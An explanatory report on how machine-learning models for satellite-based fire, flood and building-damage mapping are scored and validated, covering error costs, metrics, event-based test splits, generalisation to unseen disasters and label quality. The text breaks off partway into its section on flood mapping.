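# Assuring machine learning models used in satellite-based disaster response

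## What do disaster-mapping models do, and what does it mean to validate one?

Satellite-based disaster response uses images from orbit to work out where a fire, flood, storm or earthquake has done harm and where help should go first. For decades people did this work by eye, and many still do. The European Union's Copernicus Emergency Management Service and the United Nations' satellite centre UNOSAT both rely on experts to interpret the images, as Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues note in *HASTE* (2026), a report on the damage-mapping platform of Microsoft's AI for Good lab. Experts cannot easily assess every building in a large city on the first day.

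Machine learning models learn to map disaster damage from labelled examples, which are satellite images on which someone has marked what burned, flooded or collapsed. After a magnitude 7.4 earthquake in Colombia in August 2026, a World Food Programme system compared radar images from before and after the shock and assessed 2.1 million buildings in less than five hours. WFP (2026) puts the cost below 20 dollars. Such a system produces a very large number of claims about places that hardly anyone has visited yet. Assurance means giving evidence and argument that a model is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions.

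### Fire, flood and damage

Disaster maps use data from optical, thermal and radar sensors. Optical sensors record reflected sunlight, including near-infrared and shortwave-infrared light, which the eye cannot see. Thermal sensors record the heat that the ground gives off, by day or night. Thick cloud blocks both. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works in darkness and through cloud because the satellite sends its own radio pulses to the ground at a slant and measures what comes back (European Space Agency [ESA], *How Sentinel-1 measured movement of Venezuela quakes*, 2026). Many of the maps discussed here use data from ESA's Sentinel-1 radar mission.

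Fire mapping includes both detecting ground that is burning as the satellite passes and outlining land that has already burned. Flames radiate strongly in the mid-wave infrared, near 4 micrometres, while ground at ordinary temperatures radiates mostly at longer wavelengths. A pixel that is far brighter near 4 micrometres than its neighbours may therefore contain a fire. According to a NASA training course (2025), detection algorithms rely mainly on the mid-wave and long-wave infrared and use other bands to mask out features and reject false positives. The VIIRS sensor on American satellites uses bands at 3.74 and 11.5 micrometres for detection, according to CIRA's *VIIRS Active Fire Quick Guide* (2022). The standard VIIRS algorithm applies hand-written thresholds and compares pixels with those around them. It gives a location, a confidence level and the fire radiative power, which is the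 rate at which the fire radiates energy.

NASA warns that a fire detected by VIIRS may lie anywhere in the 375-metre square that the pixel covers. A fire that seems to straddle a road on the map may therefore be on only one side of it.

Burned land has cooled, so models map it from reflected light rather than heat. Near-infrared reflection drops when fire turns living leaves to char, and shortwave-infrared reflection tends to rise once moist vegetation is gone. A model usually compares images from before and after the fire and produces a mask, a grid that marks each pixel as burned or unburned. Some fire outlines go straight to the public. *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026) describes how Google maps the boundaries of active wildfires in 34 countries and shows them in Search and Maps, including during driving navigation.

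Floods often come with cloud, so flood mapping relies on radar. Calm water reflects the slanted radar pulse away from the satellite and appears dark. EODC's *GFM Product Output Layers*, the documentation of Copernicus's Global Flood Monitoring service, names this weak return as the method's central assumption. A dark pixel is evidence of water but not necessarily of flooding, so the service builds a reference mask of permanent and seasonal water from five years of earlier radar images, and EODC lists flood extent and total water extent as separate outputs. *Land cover and flood type govern the detection limits* (2026) notes that the Copernicus product and OPERA, an American surface-water product, define flood and surface water differently, so their maps of the same river could disagree even if neither contains an error.

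Damage mapping means assessing the damage to each building. The usual input is a pair of very sharp optical images, one from before the disaster and one from after, together with building footprints, the outlines of buildings on a map. Much of the research uses xBD, a public collection of such pairs from nineteen disasters, with more than 850,000 building outlines labelled as no damage, minor damage, major damage or destroyed. Sharp images are not always available, and *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (Dietrich, Alfredsson and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether the coarser Copernicus images can help when they are missing.

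A simple count turns pixels into buildings. In one of the two methods that Robinson and colleagues describe, an analyst labels parts of the new image, a model trains on that image alone and then classifies every pixel, and the platform computes for each building *b*

d_b = (pixels in *b* that the model predicts as damaged) / (valid pixels in *b*).

The result is a fraction between 0 and 1. Someone has to choose the threshold above which a building counts as damaged, and that choice determines whether the map misses more damaged buildings or wrongly marks more undamaged ones.

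### One map, from satellite to responder

On the evening of 24 June 2026, two earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck northern Venezuela. Two days later, the WorldView-3 satellite photographed the coastal city of La Guaira at about 34 centimetres per pixel. The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOTOSM), which coordinates volunteer mappers, used two models to assess the damage, as its *2026 Venezuela earthquake* documents. The first drew building footprints on an image from before the disaster. The second, trained on xBD, compared the images from before and after and graded the damage. HOTOSM released its first results on 28 June. After a re-run on 2 July, the count for La Guaira was 18,430 buildings. The second model graded 140 of them as destroyed, 424 as having major damage and 2,680 as having minor damage.

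HOTOSM then merged its map with a separate one from Microsoft and asked volunteers to check the flagged areas on MapSwipe, an app for checking images. In HOTOSM's *Validated damage areas*, an area is confirmed if more than half of the volunteers mark it as damaged, and otherwise stays "uncertain". The checked map was published on the Humanitarian Data Exchange, where aid agencies share data.

A United Nations coordination centre in La Guaira was running the international response, with a special cell for search-and-rescue teams. UN-SPIDER is a UN programme that connects space agencies with relief workers. *Supporting the International Response* describes how it passed satellite images, and products made from them, to the UN team in the country and to that team's analysis cell. Such maps inform decisions about where to send rescuers, how much shelter to prepare and how to route aid. HOTOSM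 calls its grades for single buildings advisory and its neighbourhood layers more robust. A coordinator could reasonably use this map to choose a district, but using it to choose a single building would be much less reasonable.

All this has to happen fast, which leaves little time to check whether the model works. Copernicus EMS has quoted production times of two hours after the image arrives for a first estimate, seven for an outline of the affected area and ten for a map of damage grades. After the 2023 wildfire in Lahaina, Hawaii, Microsoft's lab could download the imagery at 9 a.m. and delivered its assessment by 1 p.m.

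### What each error costs

A false alarm sends people to a place that does not need them. For insurers, this wastes money. *ALTIS* (2026), which presents a radar system for sorting flood claims, puts the typical cost of one visit by a loss adjuster at 300 to 800 dollars. For a rescue coordinator, it wastes time that a team could have spent at a collapsed building, and the loss is worse when there are fewer teams. *Pre-existing vulnerabilities, access constraints, and anticipated impact in earthquake-affected areas* (2026), a study by the humanitarian analysis group ACAPS, reports that suitable machinery and specialised personnel were lacking across Venezuela's earthquake-affected states.

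A miss leaves people without help. It also tends to stay hidden, because teams discover false alarms when they visit flagged sites, but nobody visits unflagged streets to check them. UN-SPIDER relays a warning from one analysis that apparent "low damage" in the centre of Valencia, Venezuela, might conceal severe damage, because rubble can mask the radar signal. Robinson and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of their lab's map of the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, which checked the map at health facilities. The map correctly left 94% of the undamaged facilities unflagged but flagged only 43% of the damaged ones, partly because the method did not count rubble outside a building's outline as damage to that building.

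Whether false alarms or missed detections are worse depends on the user. For users of fire data who find false alarms particularly harmful, NASA (2026) suggests accepting a lower detection rate to reduce them. Users for whom missing a fire would be worse may prefer more false alarms and fewer misses. The preferred balance can also change during a disaster. *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery* (2026) observes that responders' needs change as work moves from rescue to relief and then recovery. For example, a map that exaggerates damage may be good enough on the first night but a poor basis for repair grants three months later.

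### Training data, test data and reference data

Developers normally divide their labelled images into three sets. They train the model on the training set and use the validation set to make choices during development, such as when to stop training or where to put the threshold. They set the test set aside until the end, and a measurement on it is called a held-out test. Despite its name, the validation set can't be used to validate a model in the ordinary sense of checking that it does its job, because that requires data that played no part in building the model.

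How developers divide the data between training and testing matters a good deal. Buildings in one image share the same light, camera angle and local style of roof, so if some are used for training and their neighbours for testing, the test is easier than the real task. In their experiments on xBD, Robinson and colleagues split the data by scene, so every test building came from a scene not used in training. Splitting by event is stricter because it keeps whole disasters out of training.

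A held-out test measures a model's performance only on data that resemble the test data. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use, is common in disaster response. Robinson and colleagues list the usual forms: the pre-disaster image is out of date or does not exist, the new disaster is unlike any the model learned from, and the sensor, image sharpness and camera angle change from one response to the next.

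A map's score also depends on the reference data, the labels treated as the truth. These may come from a field survey, an expert who studies the same image, or a vote of volunteers, and they are not equally good. After a 2023 tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi, the Microsoft lab compared its map with observations on the ground and found a precision of 0.86 (the share of flagged buildings that were really damaged) and a recall of 0.80 (the share of damaged buildings that the model flagged). For most other responses, the lab's reference labels come from people looking at the imagery, so the scores measure agreement with an expert's reading. Those scores don't fall when the model misses damage under an intact roof, because the expert can't see it either.

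The meaning of "damaged" can vary enough to obscure differences between models. The Free Press Journal's *Satellite Data* reported that, in the week after the Venezuelan earthquakes, a preliminary radar analysis by two researchers at Oregon State University gave about 58,870 buildings as likely damaged or destroyed, while the president of the National Assembly spoke of 855. ESA cites a Copernicus figure of more than 3,000. Microsoft's map of the La Guaira coast flagged 8,400 of about 72,000 buildings. By late August, inspectors had rated 11,001 of 60,785 residential buildings as "high risk", according to official figures in DisasterAWARE's *Venezuela's June 2026 Earthquake Doublet*. The satellite sources cover different areas and measure damage in different ways, and ACAPS advised readers to treat their figures as a range. Using any of these figures as ground truth for another would require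 considerable work to reconcile their definitions.

### Scoring a map

Suppose an earthquake hits a town of 10,000 buildings and destroys 500 of them. A model flags 700 buildings as destroyed, and 400 of the flags are right.

| | Destroyed | Not destroyed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,200 | 9,300 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The model makes 300 false alarms and 100 misses. The common measures follow directly:

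- Accuracy, the share of all buildings that the model gets right, is (400 + 9,200) / 10,000 = 96%.
- Precision is 400 / 700 = 57%.
- Recall, which some fields call sensitivity, is 400 / 500 = 80%.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.57 × 0.80 / (0.57 + 0.80) = 0.67.
- Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap of the flagged and the truly destroyed sets divided by everything in either: 400 / (400 + 300 + 100) = 0.50.

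For maps of water or burned land, the same formulas apply to pixels or areas. For a single class, F1 and IoU can be calculated from each other, since IoU = F1 / (2 − F1), but IoU is lower except at 0 and 1, where the two are equal. An F1 of 0.67 in one paper and an IoU of 0.50 in another are therefore equivalent results.

The 96% accuracy figure is almost useless, because a program that never flags anything would be right about all 9,500 standing buildings and score 95%, with a recall of zero. This effect gets stronger as the target gets rarer. In Caracas, HOTOSM's model graded 246 of 157,252 buildings as destroyed. If that count were exactly right, a map showing no destroyed buildings would be 99.8% accurate.

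Precision also falls when damage is rarer, even if the model is unchanged. Suppose the earthquake had destroyed only 50 of a town's 10,000 buildings. At the same recall, the model would find 40 of them. At the same false alarm rate of 300 per 9,500 intact buildings, it would wrongly flag about 314. Precision would drop from 57% to 11%, while accuracy would rise slightly to almost 97%. A test set with a higher share of destroyed buildings than the real town will therefore overstate the model's precision there. Some papers instead report ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen damaged building above a randomly chosen intact one. ROC-AUC does not depend on how rare damage is, so it is convenient for comparing models, but it does not show how many of the buildings flagged in a particular disaster are actually damaged.

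### From a score to assurance

Even if the scores in the example came from a careful held-out test with perfect reference data, they would not settle whether anyone should use the model. A recall of 80% may be enough for ranking districts by damage, provided that the misses do not cluster in one district. It would be very hard to defend telling a rescue team that it can skip every unflagged building when the model overlooks 100 of 500 destroyed buildings. Assurance requires an argument that the evidence supports a particular use, that it holds under the conditions of that use, and that the use can tolerate the model's error. A safety case sets out that argument in a structured form.

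Existing systems already state some of their limits. UN-SPIDER's *Flood Mapping with Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 Imagery and Digital Terrain Models* explains that radar has trouble detecting water among dense vegetation and buildings, and that smooth, dry or snow-covered ground can look like water. The Copernicus flood service therefore publishes an exclusion mask over places where its method is unreliable. Microsoft's platform marked 3,000 cloud-covered buildings on the Venezuelan coast as unknown rather than intact. Robinson and colleagues describe their maps as "prioritization aids" that do not replace field validation. HOTOSM offers its Caracas layer only as a screening aid for human review, because much of the damage there is inside buildings or in weak ground storeys and is not visible from directly above.

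These statements limit what a model is used for and under what conditions. Evidence about how a model fails within those limits is harder to find. *Land cover and flood type govern the detection limits* reports that no known published study had applied red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) or systematic failure analysis to the deployment of geospatial foundation models for flood mapping. These are large models that learn from unlabelled satellite images.

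Explanation methods are one proposed source of such evidence. They estimate which inputs or internal features a model's output depended on, often as a saliency map, an image in which brighter pixels supposedly mattered more. If they work, they could expose a model that scores well for a bad reason, such as relying on a camera artifact that happened to coincide with damage in the training images, before the model is used in a disaster where that link no longer holds.

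## How accurate are building-damage models on a disaster they have not seen?

Models that grade building damage usually score lower on a new disaster than on the disasters in their training data. In some tests the score drops by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while in others the model finds almost no damage. Researchers cannot yet predict whether the drop on a new disaster will be small or severe. Most of the evidence comes from two public collections of labelled images, xBD and BRIGHT.

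### The xBD dataset and its score

xBD holds 11,034 pairs of images, each 1,024 pixels square at roughly half a metre per pixel. A commercial service outlined the buildings by hand and gave each one of four damage grades. The usual total of 850,736 outlines appears to count every building twice, once before the disaster and once after, since Dietrich and colleagues give a little over 425,000.

The grades form the Joint Damage Scale:

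| Grade | What the annotator looks for |
|---|---|
| 0, no damage | No water, burn marks or structural damage |
| 1, minor | Partly burnt, roof elements missing, visible cracks, lava nearby, or water around the building |
| 2, major | Part of a wall or roof collapsed, lava reaching the building, or water or mud all round it |
| 3, destroyed | Collapsed, burnt out, partly or wholly under water or mud, or gone |

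*xBD* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, describes its damage scale as a first attempt to cover all disaster types with one scale. It says the scale is not an authoritative rating and cannot match the precision of an in-person inspection. For floods, the written definitions of minor and major damage are almost the same. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) points out that flood grades also depend on a building's surroundings, so a house standing in water counts as damaged whether or not the water got inside.

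The xView2 competition of 2019 used xBD and set the score that most later papers report:

xView2 score = 0.3 × F1_loc + 0.7 × F1_dmg

F1_loc measures how well the model separates building pixels from everything else. F1_dmg looks only at pixels inside the true building outlines and takes the harmonic mean of the F1 scores for the four grades:

F1_dmg = 4 / (1/F1_none + 1/F1_minor + 1/F1_major + 1/F1_destroyed)

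*AB2CD* (Nitsche, Mukkavilli and colleagues, 2023) lists the winning entry's F1 scores for the four damage grades as 0.92, 0.64, 0.79 and 0.86. The harmonic mean of these scores is 0.79, and F1_loc is 0.86, so the overall score is 0.3 × 0.86 + 0.7 × 0.79 = 0.81.

The harmonic mean falls close to zero if a model does very badly on one damage grade. The competition's baseline model had an F1 of only 0.01 for major damage, which reduced its damage score to 0.03, according to the figures in Benson and Ecker (2020), *Assessing out-of-domain generalization for robust building damage detection*. Its overall score was still 0.27, nearly all of it for finding buildings. An xView2 score below about 0.3 can therefore come from a model that finds buildings well but can barely grade their damage.

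### Why the standard test is too easy

The standard training data combine 2,799 image pairs from ten disasters with 6,369 pairs, known as tier3, from nine others. *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (2024) notes that all 933 pairs in the test set come from disasters already in the training data. A second reserved set of 933 pairs also covers only those disasters, so neither set measures accuracy on a disaster the model has not seen.

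A random split like this gives a fair estimate of future accuracy if future images resemble the existing ones and the images are independent of each other. Benson and Ecker argue that neither condition holds here. Images of the same disaster resemble each other more than images of different disasters do, and a test image may show a street next to one in a training image.

A model could learn signs of damage that are specific to one disaster. In images of Joplin, Missouri, after the 2011 tornado, broken roofs look brown and blue tarpaulins often mark minor damage, according to *Multi-Hazard and Spatial Transferability of a CNN for Automated Building Damage Assessment* (Valentijn, Margutti and colleagues, 2020). In the paper's images of flooded Nepal, greener pixels go with heavier damage. A model that had learned to use tarpaulins as a sign of minor damage would do well on other Joplin streets,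 but that sign would not help it in Nepal.

Dietrich and colleagues treat the standard split as a test of a narrower case, in which analysts have already labelled part of the affected area and want a model to map the rest. Those labels rarely exist on the first day of a response. Researchers still report scores on the standard split, even in *Beyond Static Semantics* (2026), which states that the xView2 protocol does not separate the disasters used for training from those used for testing. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that many studies still cover only one disaster in one region.

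### How an event-based split works

An event-based split keeps whole disasters out of training:

1. The researcher groups all image pairs by disaster.
2. She chooses one or more disasters to hold out and removes all their images from the training and validation sets.
3. She trains the model on the remaining disasters and uses only those to decide when to stop training, where to put thresholds and which version of the model to keep.
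4. She scores the finished model on each held-out disaster.
5. She repeats the process with other disasters held out. If every disaster takes a turn, the procedure is leave-one-event-out cross-validation.

The difference between the score on familiar disasters and the score on new ones is the generalisation gap.

The choice in the second step determines how hard the test is. *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping* (2026) describes a test in which the Joplin tornado is a target and the training data contains no tornadoes, so the type of disaster is new to the model. The same study tests on a volcanic eruption and a wildfire after training on other eruptions and fires, which should be easier.

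The third step is easy to get wrong. A researcher who trains twenty versions of a model and reports the one that did best on the held-out disaster has used labels that no responder would have. *BRIGHT* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the lack of labelled images for choosing between models as one of two basic reasons why transfer to new disasters is hard.

### Early results on xBD

Valentijn and colleagues, from the Netherlands Red Cross and Aalto University, used 175,289 buildings from 13 xBD disasters. They cropped small images of each building from before and after the disaster and trained a convolutional neural network, a model that learns visual patterns from images, to assign each building a damage grade. They first trained and tested a separate model on each disaster. The macro F1, a plain average of the F1 scores for the grades, ranged from 0.33 for the Sunda tsunami to 1.00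 for the Guatemala eruption. The Guatemala score means very little because the test set had about 49 buildings, and only three were labelled as damaged.

The team then tested models on two disasters that were not in their training data. For Joplin, a model trained on four other windstorms reached a macro F1 of 0.733, or 93% of the 0.787 for a model trained on Joplin. Even in this good case, recall for destroyed buildings fell from 0.91 to 0.70.

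The models did much worse on the floods in Nepal. The best macro F1 was 0.258, or 53% of the score from local training, and it came from a model trained on a single American flood. Nobody could have known beforehand to choose that model. Training on all three of the other flood disasters gave 0.217. Labelling every building undamaged would have scored about 0.21 on the same test, so this model had learned almost nothing useful for Nepal. Valentijn and colleagues could not explain why the two cases differed so much. In their same-disaster tests, the differences between disasters were not explained by hazard type, region or satellite viewing angle.

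Benson and Ecker tested two models that locate buildings and grade their damage. On a hard split, which held back almost half of xBD, the xView2 score of a two-stream ResNet50 fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Its damage score fell from 0.70 to 0.30, while its score for locating buildings fell only from 0.83 to 0.77. The xView2 score of Dual-HRNet, which came fifth in the xView2 competition, fell from 0.75 to 0.61.

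Benson and Ecker checked whether the result depended on one hard split by defining three smaller groups of held-out disasters, each with wind, fire and water damage as far as possible. With more training data, the gap between familiar and new disasters narrowed. The ResNet50 scored slightly higher than Dual-HRNet on familiar disasters (0.74 against 0.73) but clearly lower on new ones (0.60 against 0.67). They concluded that the standard test is a poor guide to which model to deploy.

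Nitsche and colleagues repeated the three-group test with a version of the winning xView2 design. Their published scores for the standard test and for new disasters are not directly comparable, because the first come from a large ensemble (several models whose outputs are combined) and the second from a single ResNet34. The single model's F1_dmg fell from 0.76 on the standard test to 0.68 on new disasters. Most of the loss was in the major-damage grade, where F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.51. When they merged the grades and tested only whether the model could identify damaged buildings, F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.86.

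*Assessing the Generalization Ability of a Global Model* (Edinc and Bayazit, 2024) also found a large gap in accuracy between familiar and new disasters. *DisasterAdaptiveNet* (Hafner, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) re-split xBD by event and showed that complex designs that did well on the original split underperformed on unseen disasters. Hafner, Gerard and colleagues simplified the winning xView2 design and added one input, the type of disaster, which responders always know. The resulting model generalised better than several competitors.

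### Coarser images and simpler models

Dietrich and colleagues used the event-based split of Hafner and colleagues to test free images from the Copernicus satellites. Their dataset, xBD-S12, matches 10,315 xBD image pairs from 16 disasters with radar images from Sentinel-1 and optical images from Sentinel-2. A pixel covers ten metres on the ground, so they merged the three damage grades into one. They trained each model on both splits. The table compares their simple U-Net, which finds buildings and then grades them, with ChangeMamba, a more complex change-detection model, and with two geospatial foundation models, Prithvi and DOFA.

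| Model | Overall score, standard split | Overall score, new disasters | F1_loc, standard → new | F1_dmg, standard → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step U-Net | 0.761 | 0.710 | 0.597 → 0.502 | 0.831 → 0.799 |
| ChangeMamba | 0.800 | 0.655 | 0.651 → 0.362 | 0.863 → 0.780 |
| Prithvi | 0.764 | 0.634 | 0.571 → 0.437 | 0.847 → 0.718 |
| DOFA | 0.723 | 0.533 | 0.557 → 0.436 | 0.794 → 0.574 |

ChangeMamba came first on the standard split but fell well behind the U-Net on new disasters. Dietrich and colleagues suspect that ChangeMamba memorised features of particular places and events. The last two columns show that it lost most of its points because it failed to find buildings, and that its damage score ended only 0.02 below the U-Net's. A responder who already has building outlines from a public map would therefore lose little by using ChangeMamba instead of the U-Net. The foundation models,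 however, lost much of their ability to recognise damage, at least in the form tested here, which kept their main network fixed and trained only an added output stage.

The two columns of overall scores also come from partly different disasters, so the gap between them reflects differences in test set difficulty as well as the effect of novelty. Three disasters appear in both columns. The U-Net's damage score fell from 0.96 to 0.83 for the Santa Rosa wildfire and from 0.62 to 0.39 for Hurricane Matthew. It rose from 0.67 to 0.83 for the Guatemala eruption, because the standard test set has only five images of that eruption, all difficult.

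### Tests on BRIGHT

BRIGHT pairs high-resolution optical images from before a disaster with high-resolution radar images from after it. The original release covers about 385,000 buildings across 14 disasters, including explosions and armed conflict. Chen, Song and colleagues trained seven models, first on part of every disaster and then with each disaster held out in turn. They report the mean IoU over four classes: background, intact, damaged and destroyed.

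ChangeMamba's mean intersection over union (IoU) was 51.4% on familiar disasters and 39.4% on new ones. The second figure overstates how well the model assesses buildings, because background is easy to identify and counts for a quarter of the mean. If the IoU for background stays near 95%, the three building classes average only about 20%.

Results differed considerably between disasters of the same type. When ChangeMamba had no training images from the site of an eruption, its score fell by 2.5 percentage points for Goma, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and by 31 for La Palma. Chen, Song and colleagues compared the radar brightness of intact, damaged and destroyed buildings and found that it varied even between events of the same type. They suggest that street layout, building materials and the angle of the radar beam may be responsible.

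In 2026 the BRIGHT team ran an open competition with a stricter design, described in *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026). During development, teams tested their models against hidden labels from disasters already in the data. The final ranking used a 2025 wildfire in California and a 2025 hurricane in Jamaica, neither of which appeared in the earlier data. The competition scored models by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds each building, outlines it closely and grades its damage correctly.

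The team with the best score on familiar disasters, 0.513, scored 0.069 on the new ones. The winner scored 0.182 on the new disasters, and every team with ranked scores on both sets did worse on the new one. Most of the leading entries did passably on the hurricane, where most buildings were damaged but still standing, but very poorly on the wildfire, where 4,729 of 7,321 buildings had burned down. Only the winning entry scored above 0.1 on the wildfire. It estimated the type of disaster from the unlabelled images and adjusted its thresholds to match.

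Factors other than the novelty of the disasters caused part of this fall. Teams could submit up to 20 times a day in the first phase, which let them tune their models to the hidden test set. The new images also differed in sensor and season. In the runner-up's own experiment, which avoids the tuning problem, mAP fell from 0.267 on an ordinary split to 0.148 when the team held out whole disasters.

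It is unclear how well a model's rank on familiar disasters predicts its rank on new ones. In the competition, the rank correlation between the two phases was 0.35, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. For the seven models in the original BRIGHT tests, the published averages give a rank correlation of 0.75. ChangeMamba came first in those tests, although it did poorly on new disasters in xBD-S12. The correlations may differ because a single team trained all seven BRIGHT models in the same way, while each competition team had about seven weeks to tune its own model, though seven models are too few to be sure.

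### Why the disaster is the unit of evidence

Even a test set of 50,000 buildings provides limited evidence of how a model will perform on a sixth disaster if the buildings all come from five, because whatever makes the model fail on one building in a disaster tends to make it fail on the neighbouring buildings too.

A standard formula from survey statistics puts a number on this. Suppose a test covers *k* disasters with *m* buildings each, and let ρ be the correlation between the model's errors on two buildings in the same disaster. The test is then worth only as much as

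n_eff = k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent buildings. With five disasters, 4,000 buildings in each and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 20,000 buildings are worth about 50. Labelling more buildings in the same five disasters would hardly help, because n_eff can never exceed k/ρ.

The xBD-S12 results allow a calculation with real scores. On the five unseen disasters, the U-Net's damage F1 was 0.830 (Guatemala eruption), 0.385 (Hurricane Matthew), 0.690 (Nepal floods), 0.833 (Santa Rosa fire) and 0.249 (Sunda tsunami). The mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation 0.27. With five values, the 95% confidence interval for the average over all disasters is

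0.60 ± 2.78 × 0.27 / √5 = 0.60 ± 0.33,

or from 0.27 to 0.93. The average accuracy on new disasters could be poor or excellent. A responder wants to know about the next disaster in particular, and there the uncertainty is even greater. The corresponding interval is 0.60 ± 0.81, which covers the entire scale.

The same model's published overall damage score is 0.799. That score pools the pixels of all five disasters, so disasters with more building pixels count for more, and it doesn't show that the model did badly on two of the five.

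Testing on more disasters gives a more precise estimate of average accuracy. ChangeMamba's 14 held-out scores on BRIGHT give a mean IoU of 39.4%, with a confidence interval from about 35% to 44%. The prediction interval for a single further disaster is wider, from 23% to 55%. Both calculations treat the disasters as random draws from all future ones. This assumption is generous because xBD and BRIGHT contain only disasters for which somebody released suitable images, and the next one may be unlike any of them.

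Comparing two models takes fewer disasters than predicting how accurate either will be on a new one, because both face the same difficulties. ChangeMamba beat DamageFormer, another of the seven BRIGHT models, on 13 of the 14 held-out disasters. This is good evidence that ChangeMamba is the better of the two on this kind of data, but how well either would do on the next disaster remains quite uncertain. Chen, Huang and colleagues are similarly cautious about their competition, calling findings from two disasters indicative rather than statistically firm.

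### What the labels leave out

The labels in xBD and BRIGHT come largely from people looking at images taken from above. For BRIGHT, experts at Copernicus EMS, UNOSAT and the American emergency agency FEMA supplied the damage grades, with field visits in some places. The BRIGHT team then relabelled "possibly damaged" buildings as "intact" unless they could see clear structural damage. This makes the "damaged" label more trustworthy, but if a model correctly flags one of the relabelled buildings as damaged, that counts as a false alarm.

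*Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared damage labels made from satellite and drone images of the same 15,814 buildings, taken within a few days of each other after Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. Annotators graded both sets of images on the Joint Damage Scale. The labels differed for 29% of the buildings, and the satellite labels under-reported damage by at least 20% compared with the drone labels. A model that reproduced the satellite labels perfectly would therefore agree with the drone labels on only 71% of the buildings.

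Manzini and colleagues do not treat the drone images as the truth, although they are about ten times sharper than the satellite images, because the study had no ground inspections and both views can miss flood damage. Their figures also depend heavily on one storm, Hurricane Ian, which accounts for 90% of the buildings. The direction of the disagreement between drone and satellite labels is still worrying for anyone who uses satellite labels to estimate how many damaged buildings a model misses.

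Manzini and colleagues found only two studies that compared automated damage maps with inspections on the ground, one with 830 buildings and one with 172. The eleven image datasets they found for training damage models all take their labels from images, which people can misread. After Hurricane Laura in 2020, officials in Lake Charles, Louisiana, relied on drone images in place of inspections, and people misjudged the damage. According to a National Academies study that Manzini and colleagues cite, this led to the demolition of houses that could have been repaired.

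Flood damage is particularly hard to judge from above, because water can ruin the inside of a house and leave the roof untouched. Nitsche and colleagues found that their model sometimes classified buildings destroyed by floods as unaffected. On aerial images of the 2021 flood in Germany's Ahr Valley, its F1 score for destroyed buildings was 0.03. They drew no conclusion from this score because the Copernicus labels had no class for unaffected buildings, and annotators seemed to have skipped some houses and graded others in batches. Training on half of the Ahr data barely improved the model's ability to tell damaged buildings from intact ones, which fits their suspicion that poor labels caused the low score.

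Labelling errors can also cause a model's correct predictions to be scored as wrong. Valentijn and colleagues show a building in Joplin that their model graded correctly and the annotators had clearly misgraded. They also found buildings that annotators had split into two outlines with different grades.

### Can a coarse map still rank areas?

A model with mediocre scores for single buildings might still rank districts correctly by damage, and a coordinator choosing between districts does not need the right grade for every building. Dietrich and colleagues make this case for Copernicus images, which they consider valuable mainly for rapid, coarse coverage. They ran their model on the 2025 Palisades fire in Los Angeles, which was not in its training data, and found that its map closely resembled the official damage map. They could compare the two only by eye because the official data were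 not public.

Some of the results above support the argument. In the tests by Nitsche and colleagues, the models' ability to tell minor from major damage fell far more on new disasters than their ability to tell damaged from undamaged buildings. In Joplin, the model trained on other windstorms still separated destroyed buildings from the rest almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 0.984, compared with 0.990 for the model trained on local data. Most of its errors were along the edges of the tornado's path, so a coordinator looking at the map would have seen where the tornado went.

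Nepal is the counterexample, because the model that transferred best by macro F1 had a ROC-AUC of 0.395 there, below the 0.5 expected from chance. Sorting buildings by that model's output would have tended to rank destroyed buildings below the others. No combination of training disasters produced a model that scored above 0.73 on Nepal.

Adding up buildings by district removes only errors that are unrelated to the district. Suppose 300 of 1,000 buildings in district A have serious damage, mostly collapsed ground floors under intact roofs, and the model finds 40% of them. In district B, 200 of 1,000 have serious damage, mostly to roofs, and the model finds 80%. If the model also wrongly flags 3% of the other buildings in each district, it flags 141 buildings in A and 184 in B. Responders who use these totals to decide where to send the first team would choose B, although A has more seriously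 damaged buildings.

A direct test of how often this happens would rank the districts in each held-out disaster by predicted share of damaged buildings and compare that ranking with a ground survey. The studies above measure accuracy on pixels or single buildings, so they support the case for coarse maps only indirectly. Their support is much stronger for windstorms and wildfires than for floods.

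## How are flood maps validated, and do the results carry over to a new flood?

Flood-mapping models often keep most of their accuracy on floods that were not in their training data. In *Kuro Siwo*, Bountos, Sdraka and colleagues (2023) report an F1 score of 0.80 for their best model on ten floods kept out of training. On a new flood in Bolivia, two models that use optical images lost less than three percentage points of IoU, although another lost 13. The value of these figures depends on the quality of the reference masks and on how much the test images differed from the training images.

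### From an image to a flood map

Sentinel-1 sends out vertically polarised radio waves and records two returns, one vertical (VV) and one horizontal (VH). Open, calm water usually gives a weak return in both. The simplest method picks a brightness threshold and calls every darker pixel water. Otsu's method finds the threshold from the image itself by choosing the value *t* that maximises

σ²(t) = w₀(t) × w₁(t) × (μ₀(t) − μ₁(t))²

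Here w₀ and w₁ are the shares of pixels below and above *t*, and μ₀ and μ₁ are the mean brightness of each group. The method works well when water and land differ clearly in brightness, but badly when their brightness overlaps or the image contains very little water. Thresholding also treats each pixel separately, so speckle, the grainy noise in radar images, causes scattered errors. Smoothing removes many of these errors but can erase small streams.

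Neural networks use the surrounding pixels as well. A U-Net reduces the image to coarse features, then builds a full-size mask using fine detail copied from its earlier stages. Transformers compare distant parts of an image directly, which may help them follow a long, broken line of floodwater.

In optical images, water absorbs shortwave-infrared light much more strongly than green light. A common index is

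MNDWI = (G − S) / (G + S)

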